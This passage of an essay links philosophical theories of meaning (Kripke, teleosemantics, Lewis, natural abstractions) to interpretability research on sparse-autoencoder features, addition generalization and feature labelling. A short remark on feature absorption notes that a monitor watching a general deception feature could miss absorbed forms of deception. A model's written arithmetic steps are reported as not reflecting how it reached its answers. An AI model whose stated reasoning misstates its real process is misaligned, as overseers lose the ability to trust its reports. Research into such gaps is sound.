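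Many philosophers try to explain error through function. A heart that stops pumping has failed because its function is to pump. On teleosemantic theories, which Landau and Keren trace to Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, an internal state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, gives the example of cats that can represent birds, which eat better and have more offspring, so the ability spreads.

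Training could play the role of evolution in a network. Suppose training strengthened the horse feature because the feature helped the network classify horses correctly. Its response to dim cows did not help with this, so that response would count as a mistake.

But if this is right, the weights alone don't settle where a network's concepts apply. Two teams could end up with networks that have exactly the same weights. Suppose one team trained its network to detect horses, and the network never quite learned to exclude cows in dim light, while the other team wanted a detector for both. The two networks have the same activations on every input, but responding to a cow in dim light is a mistake in the first and correct in the second.

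A third copy might have no history at all, since a random number generator could in principle produce the weights of a trained network. Donald Davidson imagined a similar case, in which lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces an exact duplicate of a person. Classical teleosemantics implies that the duplicate's thoughts aren't about anything, which many people find hard to believe. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's version of the theory, on which the duplicate has no settled content at first but acquires it by interacting with the world and learning from feedback. Shea also lets functions come from design, which could help the theory account for a network that has stopped learning.

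A system's history can also fail to settle where its concepts apply. A frog's eye may have the function of locating flies, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a rival hypothesis on which its function is to locate black dots. Both hypotheses explain how the frog gets fed. Similarly, if every wolf in the training data stood in snow, a snow detector reduced the network's errors exactly as much as a wolf detector would have. Boghossian concludes that facts about function become unclear just where they are needed to solve the disjunction problem.

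Cappelen and Dever also look for content in a network's causal links to the world, particularly those formed in training, rather than in its internal computation. They discuss training data with wrong labels. Suppose people labelled 20 dimly lit cows as horses. Training rewarded the network for calling those cows horses, so the cows are part of its causal history. Excluding them requires saying that the labels were wrong, which assumes that "horse" already had a meaning for the people who labelled the cows.

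Kripke's own reply to the sceptic, as Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) summarize it in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, is that an answer counts as correct because it survives a community's practice of correction. They add that a speaker is corrected continually, whereas a network under test is compared only with a benchmark, a fixed record of earlier judgements. Still, a community can supply a standard for much of what language models do. If a model writes "68 + 57 = 5" in English, English speakers can call it wrong whatever the weights contain. An internal feature with no human name has no such standard, because no community uses its concept or corrects anyone for misusing it.

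### Are some groupings more natural than others?

David Lewis proposed an answer that needs neither a history nor a community. He held that some groupings are more natural than others, and that when several fit the facts about use equally well, the most natural one is the meaning. Addition is more natural than quus, and "horse" is more natural than "horse or dim cow". Kripke had rejected a similar appeal to simplicity, but Lewis made naturalness part of what determines meaning, not just evidence about it.

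Lewis's proposal could cover features without human names, but it may make a network's concepts seem more natural than they are. Networks can learn groupings that look very unnatural to us, such as the one Zhang and colleagues imagined that puts tigers and cars together. If we always prefer the natural reading, we will mistake some of these groupings for ordinary concepts applied with many errors.

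According to John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, different learners settle on the same groupings because the world itself favours certain summaries. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which one agent's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's. It considers two agents that make the same predictions about some data but explain them with different hidden variables. Roughly, a hidden variable is natural if the parts of the data are independent of each other once you know it, and if you could work it out even with any one part missing. The bias of a coin is an example, because once you know it, one batch of tosses tells you nothing more about another, and you can estimate it from any large batch. The theorems allow small departures from these conditions. The paper also argues that concepts converge widely in practice, among people and between people and AI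 systems, though this isn't guaranteed. To apply the theorems to a network, a researcher would have to show that it makes the same predictions we do and that its concepts meet the conditions.

In 2023 GPT-4 wrote *Wittgenstein's Language Games and the Critique of the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* with feedback from Chris Leong. The essay argues that the meanings of words depend on their use in varied and changing social practices, so we shouldn't expect one fixed set of abstractions. A commenter replied that the hypothesis is about concepts, and that one word can pick out different natural abstractions in different contexts. I think this reply answers most of the essay. Another commenter raised the more serious doubt that a concept's usefulness depends on what a system is trying to do, so systems with different aims may share only some concepts.

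Researchers have measured convergence by taking many pairs of inputs and checking whether two networks treat the same pairs as similar. Landau and Keren discuss the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that larger and better models agree more on this measure because they all approximate the same reality. They also report that when Gröger and colleagues corrected for larger networks being more likely to agree by chance, in a 2026 reanalysis, much of the apparent convergence disappeared, though some local similarities remained. Even perfect agreement wouldn't solve the disjunction problem, because two networks could agree completely while both responding to dim cows as well as horses.

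An account with complete extent could report the inputs on which each feature is active, which the weights determine once someone has chosen the features and thresholds. It could instead report the inputs on which each feature should be active. It would then have to state the standard, such as the goal of training or ordinary English usage, and some features may not have one.

### Addition beyond the training range

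Barman and colleagues connect Kripke's argument to experiments. They reason that success on a finite set of sums can't establish that a model has learned addition, even if some of the sums are unlike those in training. So they test whether the model keeps applying the rule as the numbers grow.

In the main addition experiments, small language models were trained on 50,000 sums with numbers of up to $n$ digits, then tested on sums with longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. Some models were plain, and others had extra help. An "auxiliary" version receives an additional numerical code for each number, and training encourages it to keep track of things like digit positions and carries. An "Abacus" version receives a signal marking which column each digit belongs to.

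| Model | Longest numbers in training | Version | Within training range | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | plain | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | auxiliary | 97.69% | 26.65% | 0.10% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | plain | 76.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | auxiliary | 98.50% | 73.40% | 10.35% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Abacus | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |
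| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | plain | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | auxiliary | 99.11% | 33.55% | 8.18% |

Barman and colleagues say the plus/quus problem predicts the collapse, but I don't think it does. Kripke's argument applies just as well to a network that adds million-digit numbers perfectly, since its answers would also fit a quus-like function that differs from addition only on longer numbers. The argument also applies to people, whose accuracy on longer sums doesn't usually drop to zero.

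The collapse shows that these networks don't compute addition for all the inputs they accept. If a researcher had tested the plain Qwen model only on numbers of up to 20 digits and labelled its mechanism "adds two numbers", the label would have been wrong for nearly every sum of slightly longer numbers.

A network's failure to add longer numbers doesn't show which rule it learned. It may have learned a method for carrying that works for any number of columns, but be unable to tell which digits line up once the numbers get too long. Or it may have learned a separate set of shortcuts for each length. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers test both the ability to represent the numerals and the ability to apply the procedure. The Abacus result suggests that lining up the digits is a large part of the difficulty, because the column signal contains no instructions for carrying.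 But the Abacus network was trained separately, so its success can't show that the plain network had learned to carry.

They also probed the Llama model, using numbers up to 999. In the plain version, a probe read the last digit of the sum with only 12.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. In the auxiliary version the accuracy was 84.8%, yet that version still got almost every sum wrong when the numbers were three or four digits longer than in training. A network can therefore contain readable information about a sum without having a procedure that works for longer numbers.

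Another set of experiments tested abstraction with 214 pairs of school mathematics problems. In one pair, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The model has to express her income as $(a - b - c)d$ and then use its own formula to solve the second problem, about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest at $17 each. Qwen3-32B solved 91.6% of the second problems directly and 86.9% by using its formula. The smaller Qwen3-8B solved almost as many directly (90.2%) but only 72.0% by using its formula.

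When the largest quantity in each problem had 13 digits, Qwen3-32B's score with its formula fell to 43.5%. But it scored only 45.3% when it attempted the same problems directly with the value of each variable supplied. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from calculating with large numbers rather than from failing to recognize that the formula still applies.

In the recursion test, the prompt contained a complete rule for adding one column at a time, and the model had to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but followed the rule correctly in only 24 of them. At 35 digits, it got 39% of the sums right. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote a zero for every digit of the result in its steps and then gave the correct answer, 96,460, so the answer did not come from the steps it wrote.

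These were open models of at most 70 billion parameters, and Barman and colleagues turned off the Qwen models' extended reasoning, so the scores don't measure what the strongest current systems can do. The recursion result matters here because a model's correct answers and the steps it writes down may not reveal how it reached those answers. The weights contain the procedure that ran. If researchers traced it and found a general method for carrying that fails only because the column signals run out at 20 digits, they would have a good reason to describe the network as adding and sometimes breaking down. They would not have that reason if they found only shortcuts for particular lengths. Kripke's sceptic would still ask what makes the failures count as failures, but the researchers would know much more about where to expect them.

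## How do researchers find out where a concept applies?

Since nobody can compute a feature's value on every possible input, researchers use samples to estimate which inputs it applies to. They collect inputs on which the feature is active, write a label for them, score the label on new text, and measure the feature's specificity and sensitivity. Then they change the feature's value and see how the network's output changes. A label that does well at one of these steps may still fail at the next.

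### Collecting examples and writing a label

Researchers run a large body of text through the network and record the feature's value at every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The quickest way to write a label is to read the passages with the highest values, but these show only the top of the feature's range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that samples more of this range. It takes up to ten of the strongest examples, then sorts all the examples where the feature is active from weakest to strongest, divides them into four equal groups and takes five from each. Each example is a token and up to 32 tokens before it. A language model reads the examples and writes a one-sentence label for the feature.

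Every example is a case where the feature is active, but the label is a guess about all the other cases, and it depends on which texts the researcher used. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) read the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of several neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora asked what various songs mean, those from Wikipedia began with a date and described a historical event, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had no reason to doubt the label it suggested.

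"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" reports an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four collections of sentences. Both annotators saw a pattern in 82% of the sets of sentences that scored highest along random directions, compared with 80% for neurons and 14% for sentences picked at random. So a clear theme among the top examples isn't evidence that a direction represents a concept. The themes arise partly because each collection occupied its own region of BERT's activation space, and sentences close together in that space tended to be about similar things. The highest-scoring sentences in any direction are often close together, so they often share a topic.

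That study predates sparse autoencoders for language models, whose features separate topics better than neurons do. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how far apart a unit's activations are for four kinds of news article, on a scale from 0 to 1. The neurons of the language model Gemma-2-2B averaged 0.366, and the features of a dictionary of about 65,000 averaged 0.709. Some overlap remained. When the researchers listed the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech, about 38% of the neurons and about 18% of the features in a smaller dictionary appeared on all four lists.

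SAE features can still get the wrong label. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined public dictionaries for the language model Llama 3.1, with labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. A feature labeled "references to coffee" was active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". A feature for Morocco was active on "mor" in "morsel" and "morals". One for "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was also active on text about a photographer adjusting the exposure of a picture. Another supposedly tracked mentions of climate change but was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

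Ronge and colleagues chose these cases to show that such failures exist, so we can't use them to estimate how common the failures are. Some labels were mostly accurate. For example, another coffee feature was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, though not on a few specialised ones such as "ristretto".

### Scoring the label on new text

*DECODE* (2026) points out that reading more active examples can't show that a label is specific enough. The label "text", for example, would fit every active example of every feature. Researchers therefore also test labels on passages where the feature is inactive.

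*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests a feature's label by having a second language model use it to judge up to 50 passages where the feature is active and 50 random ones where it isn't. The score is the chance that the model ranks an active passage above an inactive one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Random passages make the test easy because most have nothing to do with the label. The procedure therefore also includes up to 50 harder passages, where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active.

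Even a good test of this kind can miss some of the cases where a feature is active. Suppose the "coff" feature is active 1,000 times in a body of text, 990 times on coffee and 10 times on coffins. A random sample of 50 active passages has about a 60% chance of containing no coffins. If it contains one, the score for the label "coffee" drops only slightly. The score weights each kind of case by how common it is in the text, but an account of where a concept applies has to get the rare kinds right too.

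Scoring can also favour labels that are too broad. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that scores depend disproportionately on recall, the share of a feature's activations that the label accounts for. A label that covers everything the feature responds to can therefore score well even if it also covers much else. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a feature labelled as being about web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label didn't activate the feature at all, but texts based on a narrower label, about the programming language Dart, activated it strongly.

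Some scoring formulas barely test the label. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) found that many commonly used scores stayed the same after massive changes to the data recording where each concept was present. Such scores can't show that a label has the right boundary.

The results also depend on which test texts are used. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) had AI agents search for a feature that detects Portuguese, then tested their candidates on eight new Portuguese sentences and twelve controls. Features that looked promising on the agents' own test texts often did worse on the new ones.

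Researchers usually compare whole dictionaries using SAEBench, a standard set of tests that includes automatic label scoring. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of these tests and found that the labelling score was very repeatable. Five runs on one dictionary, each with a different random seed, averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. A repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin checked some of the other tests using SAEs trained on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. The labelling score couldn't be checked this way because the artificial features don't correspond to anything in language.

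Two of the other tests failed the audit. One, Targeted Probe Perturbation, switches off the features most important to one concept's probe and checks whether the probes for related concepts still work. The other, Spurious Correlation Removal, starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. It then switches off the features for the irrelevant attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears. At some settings, both tests gave dictionaries worse scores the longer they were trained, and the second could give lower scores to dictionaries closer to the truth.

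In the most reliable test, researchers trained probes on small numbers of features, using 113 datasets. But only seven of 34 scores could reliably distinguish similar dictionaries, and four of those measured only reconstruction. A small improvement on most of these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that one dictionary matches a network's concepts better than another.

### Specificity and the Golden Gate Bridge

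A feature's specificity is how often the concept is present when the feature is active. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) measured it for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, one of about 34 million in their largest dictionary for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. They collected roughly 1,000 activations and asked a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well each one fitted the label. A 3 meant that the label cleanly identified the text, a 2 that it was loosely related, a 1 that it was vaguely or distantly related, and a 0 that it was irrelevant.

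When the feature was strongly active, the text was nearly always about the bridge. At weaker activations the ratings fell, and the examples included other bridges, monuments and landmarks in San Francisco. Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations, which differ in what they imply about where the concept applies.

The strength of the activation might represent the model's confidence that the bridge is present. If so, a weak activation is like a low probability, and the concept doesn't apply to other landmarks. Or the strength might represent how typical an example is, as in prototype theory, and the other landmarks may then be marginal members of a wider concept. The label might also be slightly wrong, since the bridge could be the best example of a concept such as "famous sights of San Francisco".

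The remaining explanations treat the weak activations as noise. The SAE may have failed to separate neighbouring features cleanly, or Claude's own directions may interfere with each other because they aren't exactly perpendicular. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations by rating existing text, but they might by testing new inputs. For example, nobody who reads the name Alcatraz would confuse it with the bridge, so if a passage that names Alcatraz still activates the feature weakly, low confidence is a poor explanation.

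Templeton and colleagues weren't very worried about the weak activations. The strongest ones have the most effect on the model's behaviour, and setting very weak ones to zero can improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error. These are good reasons to ignore weak activations when predicting typical behaviour, but the researcher's choice of threshold then partly determines the concept's measured extent. Raising the threshold removes the doubtful cases, and it may also remove real references to the bridge that activate the feature only weakly.

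### Sensitivity

Sensitivity is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure, because they had no unbiased way to produce texts about a concept. As a basic check, they tested the bridge feature on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages. In every language, it had the highest average activation of any feature. These sentences are very central cases, though, and a feature could do well on them but miss a passing reference to "the red bridge north of the city".

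In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured a feature's sensitivity without using a label. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated the feature and asked it to write ten new ones of the same kind. They defined sensitivity as the share of new passages that activated the feature. In early trials they also gave the model an automatically generated label, but the passages it wrote were then less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

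They applied the method to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with labelling scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Ten passages per feature is a small sample, but chance can't easily explain this many low scores. If every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.9 and the passages were independent, only about two of the 1,347 would score 0.5 or less.

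Bad writing doesn't explain most of the new passages' failures to activate a feature. People compared passages with the feature's original examples without knowing where each passage came from. They judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that had activated it. The people and the model may still have overlooked a subtle property that the originals shared, in which case the feature responds to something narrower than anyone noticed.

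Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. This suggests that enlarging a dictionary can make it harder to describe where each feature applies, even though it should help researchers make a complete list. The averages cover only fairly common features that still responded when their examples were shortened, and these conditions excluded 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries.

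High sensitivity on this measure also doesn't show that a feature covers the concept named in its label. If all 15 passages describe cappuccinos, the new ones will too, and the feature can score 100% without responding to tea or even to other kinds of coffee. The method tests whether the feature responds consistently on passages similar to its known examples, without searching for members of the concept that look different.

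### Detection, separation and approximation

Zhang and colleagues treat concepts as sets to define exactly what it means to separate or approximate a concept, and they add a weaker notion, detection. Let $C$ be the set of activations produced by examples of a human concept, and let $X$ be the set produced by all the available data. For a group of one or more features $M$, let $\theta_M$ be the set of points in $X$ where every feature in the group is active.

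The group detects the concept if it misses none of it, or at most a part with zero probability:

$$\mu(C \setminus \theta_M) = 0$$

Here $C \setminus \theta_M$ is the part of $C$ outside $\theta_M$, and $\mu$ gives the probability of drawing a point from it. Detection requires perfect sensitivity but no specificity, so a feature that was active on every input would detect every concept. The group separates the concept if it also excludes everything else in the data:

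$$\theta_M = C$$

Approximation concerns the whole activation space. Let $\tilde\theta_M$ be the region of that space where every feature in the group is active. The group approximates the concept to within $\varepsilon$ if

$$\nu(C \,\Delta\, \tilde\theta_M) \leq \varepsilon$$

where $C \,\Delta\, \tilde\theta_M$ contains the points that are in one set but not the other. The probability measure $\nu$ can give weight to regions outside $X$.

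Suppose a collection of photographs shows horses, cows and male lions. One feature is active on animals with hooves, and another on animals with manes. Each feature detects horses, but neither separates them, because the first is also active on cows and the second on male lions. Together they separate horses perfectly in this collection, but they would fail on zebras, which have both hooves and manes. If the distribution $\nu$ gives zebras a probability of 0.1, the approximation error is at least 0.1. Researchers have to choose how much weight $\nu$ gives zebras, because the original photographs don't determine it.

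The framework also shows that some concepts can't be described this way. In an SAE that uses ReLU, each feature is active on a half-space, as in Xiong's model of concepts, and an overlap of half-spaces has no dents or holes. If things outside a concept lie between its members in activation space, no such group of features can separate the concept from them, however large the dictionary is.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well real features match simple concepts, using 36 dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. The concepts were the first letters of 168,964 tokens. For each letter, they chose the narrowest feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it. Only 5% of these features closely matched their letter. The feature for "b", for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox".

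The researchers then looked for a rule that would correctly describe which tokens such a feature applies to. A rule for the "b" feature had an F1 score of 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary. They could find this error because a vocabulary is small enough to check in full. For concepts that apply to sentences or photographs, researchers usually have only the held-out score.

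### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes one reason why a feature can be inactive on an obvious example of its concept. One feature for Gemma-2-2B appeared to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", even though the model could spell that word and a probe could identify its first letter from the activations. A separate feature for the word "short" was active instead.

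The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" by a direction $s$ and the word "short" by a perpendicular direction $t$, both of length 1. The activations for "short" are then $s + t$. An SAE with a feature for each direction reconstructs them using two features with the value 1, so the penalty is $2\lambda$. Another SAE could have a feature for "short" that points along $(s + t)/\sqrt{2}$. It reconstructs the same activations using one feature with the value $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is only about $1.41\lambda$. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the second SAE, in which the "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short".

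Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a small simulation with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only with another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S".

They also tested whether the "short" feature carried the information about the first letter. Switching it off had a much larger effect on the model's spelling of "short" than switching off any other feature. When they first removed the part of its direction that matched the "starts with S" probe, switching it off no longer had this effect. They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main feature doesn't activate at all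 and a single other feature takes its place.

A later analysis by Zhang and colleagues suggests that absorption is more complicated than a narrow concept taking over part of a broader one. In one dictionary, the main feature for "s" missed 682 tokens that begin with the letter. A feature for the fragment "st" was active on 306 of them, but also on "estanding", which begins with E. Almost none of the absorbing features they found were narrower cases of the feature they replaced, and on average about half the tokens that activated them didn't begin with the letter. The dictionary seems to group words differently from human categories, rather than just leaving gaps in them.

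Because of absorption, a feature can be inactive where the network's concept still applies. Gemma still had the information that "short" begins with S, but a researcher who assumed that the concept applies only where the feature is active would wrongly conclude that it didn't. This mistake could be serious for a concept like deception, because a monitor watching only the general deception feature would miss any kind of deception that a more specific feature had absorbed.

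### Changing a feature's value

These tests show when a feature is active, but not whether the network uses it. To find out, researchers change the feature's value while the network is running, which they call steering, or clamping if they hold the value fixed. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value, Claude described itself as the bridge.

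Steering can also expose a wrong label. Ronge and colleagues gave Llama a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. Llama normally continued with "coffin", but when they strongly suppressed the supposed coffee feature, it wrote words such as "casket". This effect matched the text the feature was active on rather than its label.

But steering is better evidence about a feature's effects than about what the feature applies to. Setting a feature to ten times its highest normal value puts the model in a state that ordinary text never produces, so the result is little evidence of what a weak activation does. The effects can also be erratic. When Ronge and colleagues turned a tennis feature up slightly, the sport Llama named as its favourite changed from baseball to soccer. Llama discussed tennis only when they turned the feature up further.

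Fereidouni and colleagues compared ways to remove a concept from a model while leaving others alone. Zeroing whole features worked better than zeroing whole neurons in only 19 of 40 comparisons. When they instead reduced each activation according to how typical its value was of the target concept, features worked better than neurons in 38 of 40. The same feature can therefore serve several concepts, with different values typical of each. When it does, a single threshold may not mark where any one of them applies.

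### The code error feature, test by test

Templeton and colleagues combined several of these methods to study one of about a million features in a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. They first noticed it in a short Python program meant to add two numbers called "left" and "right". The second name was misspelled as "rihgt", and the feature was active almost continuously from there on. Many labels fit a single example like this, so they chose further inputs to rule some of them out.

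| Input | Feature | Label that the result counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Python code with "rihgt" | active | |
| Similar mistakes in C and Scheme | active | "errors in Python" |
| English directions that say "turn rihgt" | inactive | "typos" |
| Python code that divides 1 by 0 | active | "typos in code" |
| A Python function told to repeat a message −1 times | active | "typos in code" |

They then read other examples that activated the feature. These included programs that overflowed an array, added text to a number, wrote to an invalid memory address or asserted that 1 equals 2. They concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code.

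To find out whether Claude used the feature, the researchers clamped it to three times its maximum on a program with no bugs. Claude invented an error message instead of printing the sum. Next they clamped the feature to minus five times its maximum on the program with the typo. Claude printed 3, the answer the program would have given without the typo. When they added another Python prompt at the end for a new line of code, Claude rewrote the function correctly. They describe this last result as somewhat delicate because it depended on the details of the prompt.

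These results fit the label "error in code", but most of them also fit "an error message is about to appear". Faulty programs usually produce such messages, and clamping the feature up or down made one appear or disappear. Two results favour the original label. The feature was active on the function that repeats a message −1 times, which Python runs without an error, printing nothing, although Claude may have expected an error message anyway. The feature also affected how Claude rewrites a function, which would be less likely if it only predicted error messages.

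Templeton and colleagues say in a footnote that they haven't shown that the feature covers every kind of code error, and that they suspect many features represent different kinds. Their tests mainly measured specificity. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, they hadn't shown that the feature detects code errors, let alone separates them from everything else. To show either, they would have needed a representative collection of code errors, including ones that look nothing like the examples they started from.

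A function called "add" that subtracts would be a hard case. It runs and returns a number, and its only fault is that it doesn't match its name. If the code-error feature didn't activate on it, the feature might be missing a real error, another feature might have absorbed this kind of error, or Claude's concept might cover only code that is faulty regardless of what the programmer intended. A researcher could start to tell these apart by training a probe on such functions. If the probe failed on new ones, absorption would become less likely, though the information could still be there in a form that a simple probe can't read.

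## How much do present lists of features leave out?

Testing the features in a dictionary can't reveal a concept that has no feature. To find out what a dictionary leaves out, researchers have to start from something other than its features, such as a set of things the network can correctly describe. Templeton and colleagues did this in 2024 with the boroughs of London. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. But the largest dictionary, with about 34 million features, had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

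### Rare concepts

For each concept they tested, the researchers gave Claude a phrase that named it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features that were most active on the last token. Claude then wrote an explanation of what activates each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation identified the concept, or part of it, as the main thing that activates the feature. An explanation that described mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman didn't qualify, but one that described mid-20th-century physicists, "especially Richard Feynman", barely qualified.

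"Scaling Monosemanticity" examined which concepts lacked features in its dictionaries, using 100 to 200 concepts from each of four groups: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. It counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. The counts are rough, since a search for the element lead also finds the verb. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones didn't. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts.

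The cut-off was similar across the groups and depended on the number of alive features, those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The last column of the table gives one divided by this number. A dictionary had a 50% chance of including a concept whose frequency was slightly below that value.

| Features in the dictionary | Share that were dead | Alive features | Mentions per billion tokens at the cut-off |
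|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | about 970 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | about 370 |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | about 83 |

If the pattern continues, a dictionary needs about a billion alive features to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. That is 83 times as many alive features as the largest dictionary had. If 65% of the features were still dead, the whole dictionary would need nearly three billion. Templeton and colleagues note that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, the training data must grow in proportion too. Training compute is proportional to the number of features times the amount of data, so it would rise roughly 7,000-fold (83 × 83). These estimates extrapolate a long way from three dictionaries for one layer of one model.

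The count of alive features is unreliable for very rare concepts. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens has about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 10 million tokens, so even a good feature for it would usually be counted as dead.

It is also unclear whether features are missing because their concepts were rare in the SAE's training data or in Claude's. The two sets of text were very similar, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. If rarity in the SAE's data is the cause, researchers could find features for the missing boroughs by training an SAE on more text about London, but they could do this only for gaps they already knew about.

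A dictionary can lack a feature for a concept and still capture the information, because several features can specify a concept together. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify. Similarly, a dictionary with no feature for Bexley might describe it using features for London boroughs and for the city's south-eastern suburbs. Claude itself might represent Bexley this way, in which case there is no Bexley direction for an SAE to find. A complete list would then have to include the combinations that Claude uses as well as the single directions.

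The dictionary covered 60% of the boroughs, which the researchers chose because people already have a list of them. Nobody has a list of all Claude's concepts, so the test can't show that the dictionary covered 60% of those.

### The part that a dictionary fails to rebuild

Reconstruction error measures what is missing without requiring such a list. Researchers usually report it as the fraction of variance unexplained:

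$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

The real and rebuilt activations are $h$ and $\hat{h}$, and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation over all inputs. The unexplained fraction of the variance is 0 if the reconstruction is perfect and 1 if it is always the average. The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left at most 35% of the variance unexplained.

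*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines what the unexplained part consists of. It may consist of features the SAE hasn't learned yet. If the network has a direction for Bexley but the dictionary has no feature for it, the error will contain that direction whenever a text mentions Bexley. A linear formula can predict this part of the error from the activations, because a dot product measures how strongly Bexley is present in them.

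The researchers therefore fitted linear formulas that predict the error from the activations. They used public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, fitted each formula on 150,000 sets of activations and tested it on another 97,000. The formulas explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. Larger dictionaries had smaller errors, and a smaller share of those errors was predictable.

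The remainder, called nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of the Gemma models as the dictionaries grew, provided that the number of features active at once stayed the same. In some other layers it seemed to shrink a little. If the middle-layer trend continues, larger dictionaries will keep capturing missing features but will never remove this part of the error. Larger and smaller dictionaries also had high error on mostly the same tokens.

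Engels and colleagues suggest that nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features than linear error. To check, they split the error from a single dictionary into its linear and nonlinear parts and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features scored about five percentage points lower for interpretability. Both differences fit the suggestion, but they are small.

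They also tried a slower method of choosing which features to activate, with the same dictionary. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so the encoder's selection of features probably isn't the main cause of that error. The nonlinear error also contains information the network uses. When they added either part of the error back into the network, its predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

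A dictionary with no reconstruction error could still give the wrong list, as in the earlier example where an SAE described salmon pink as dark red.

### Curved features

A dictionary can also grow without covering many new concepts. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle, with 11 p.m. next to midnight. An SAE has to approximate the circle with straight directions. Each feature covers an arc, and the arcs get narrower as the SAE gets more features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on such a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of features. An SAE might therefore use extra features to divide the day more finely instead of to represent rare concepts.

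Their model treats training as a decision about how to share out $N$ features. If concept $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ features, the total loss is

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

An ordinary concept needs only one feature, and adding more doesn't help. If all concepts were like this, the best dictionary of $N$ features would have one for each of the $N$ most common concepts, which fits the result for chemical elements. But for a curved concept, the loss may fall gradually with the number of features $n$ used for it, as $L(n) = n^{-\beta}$.

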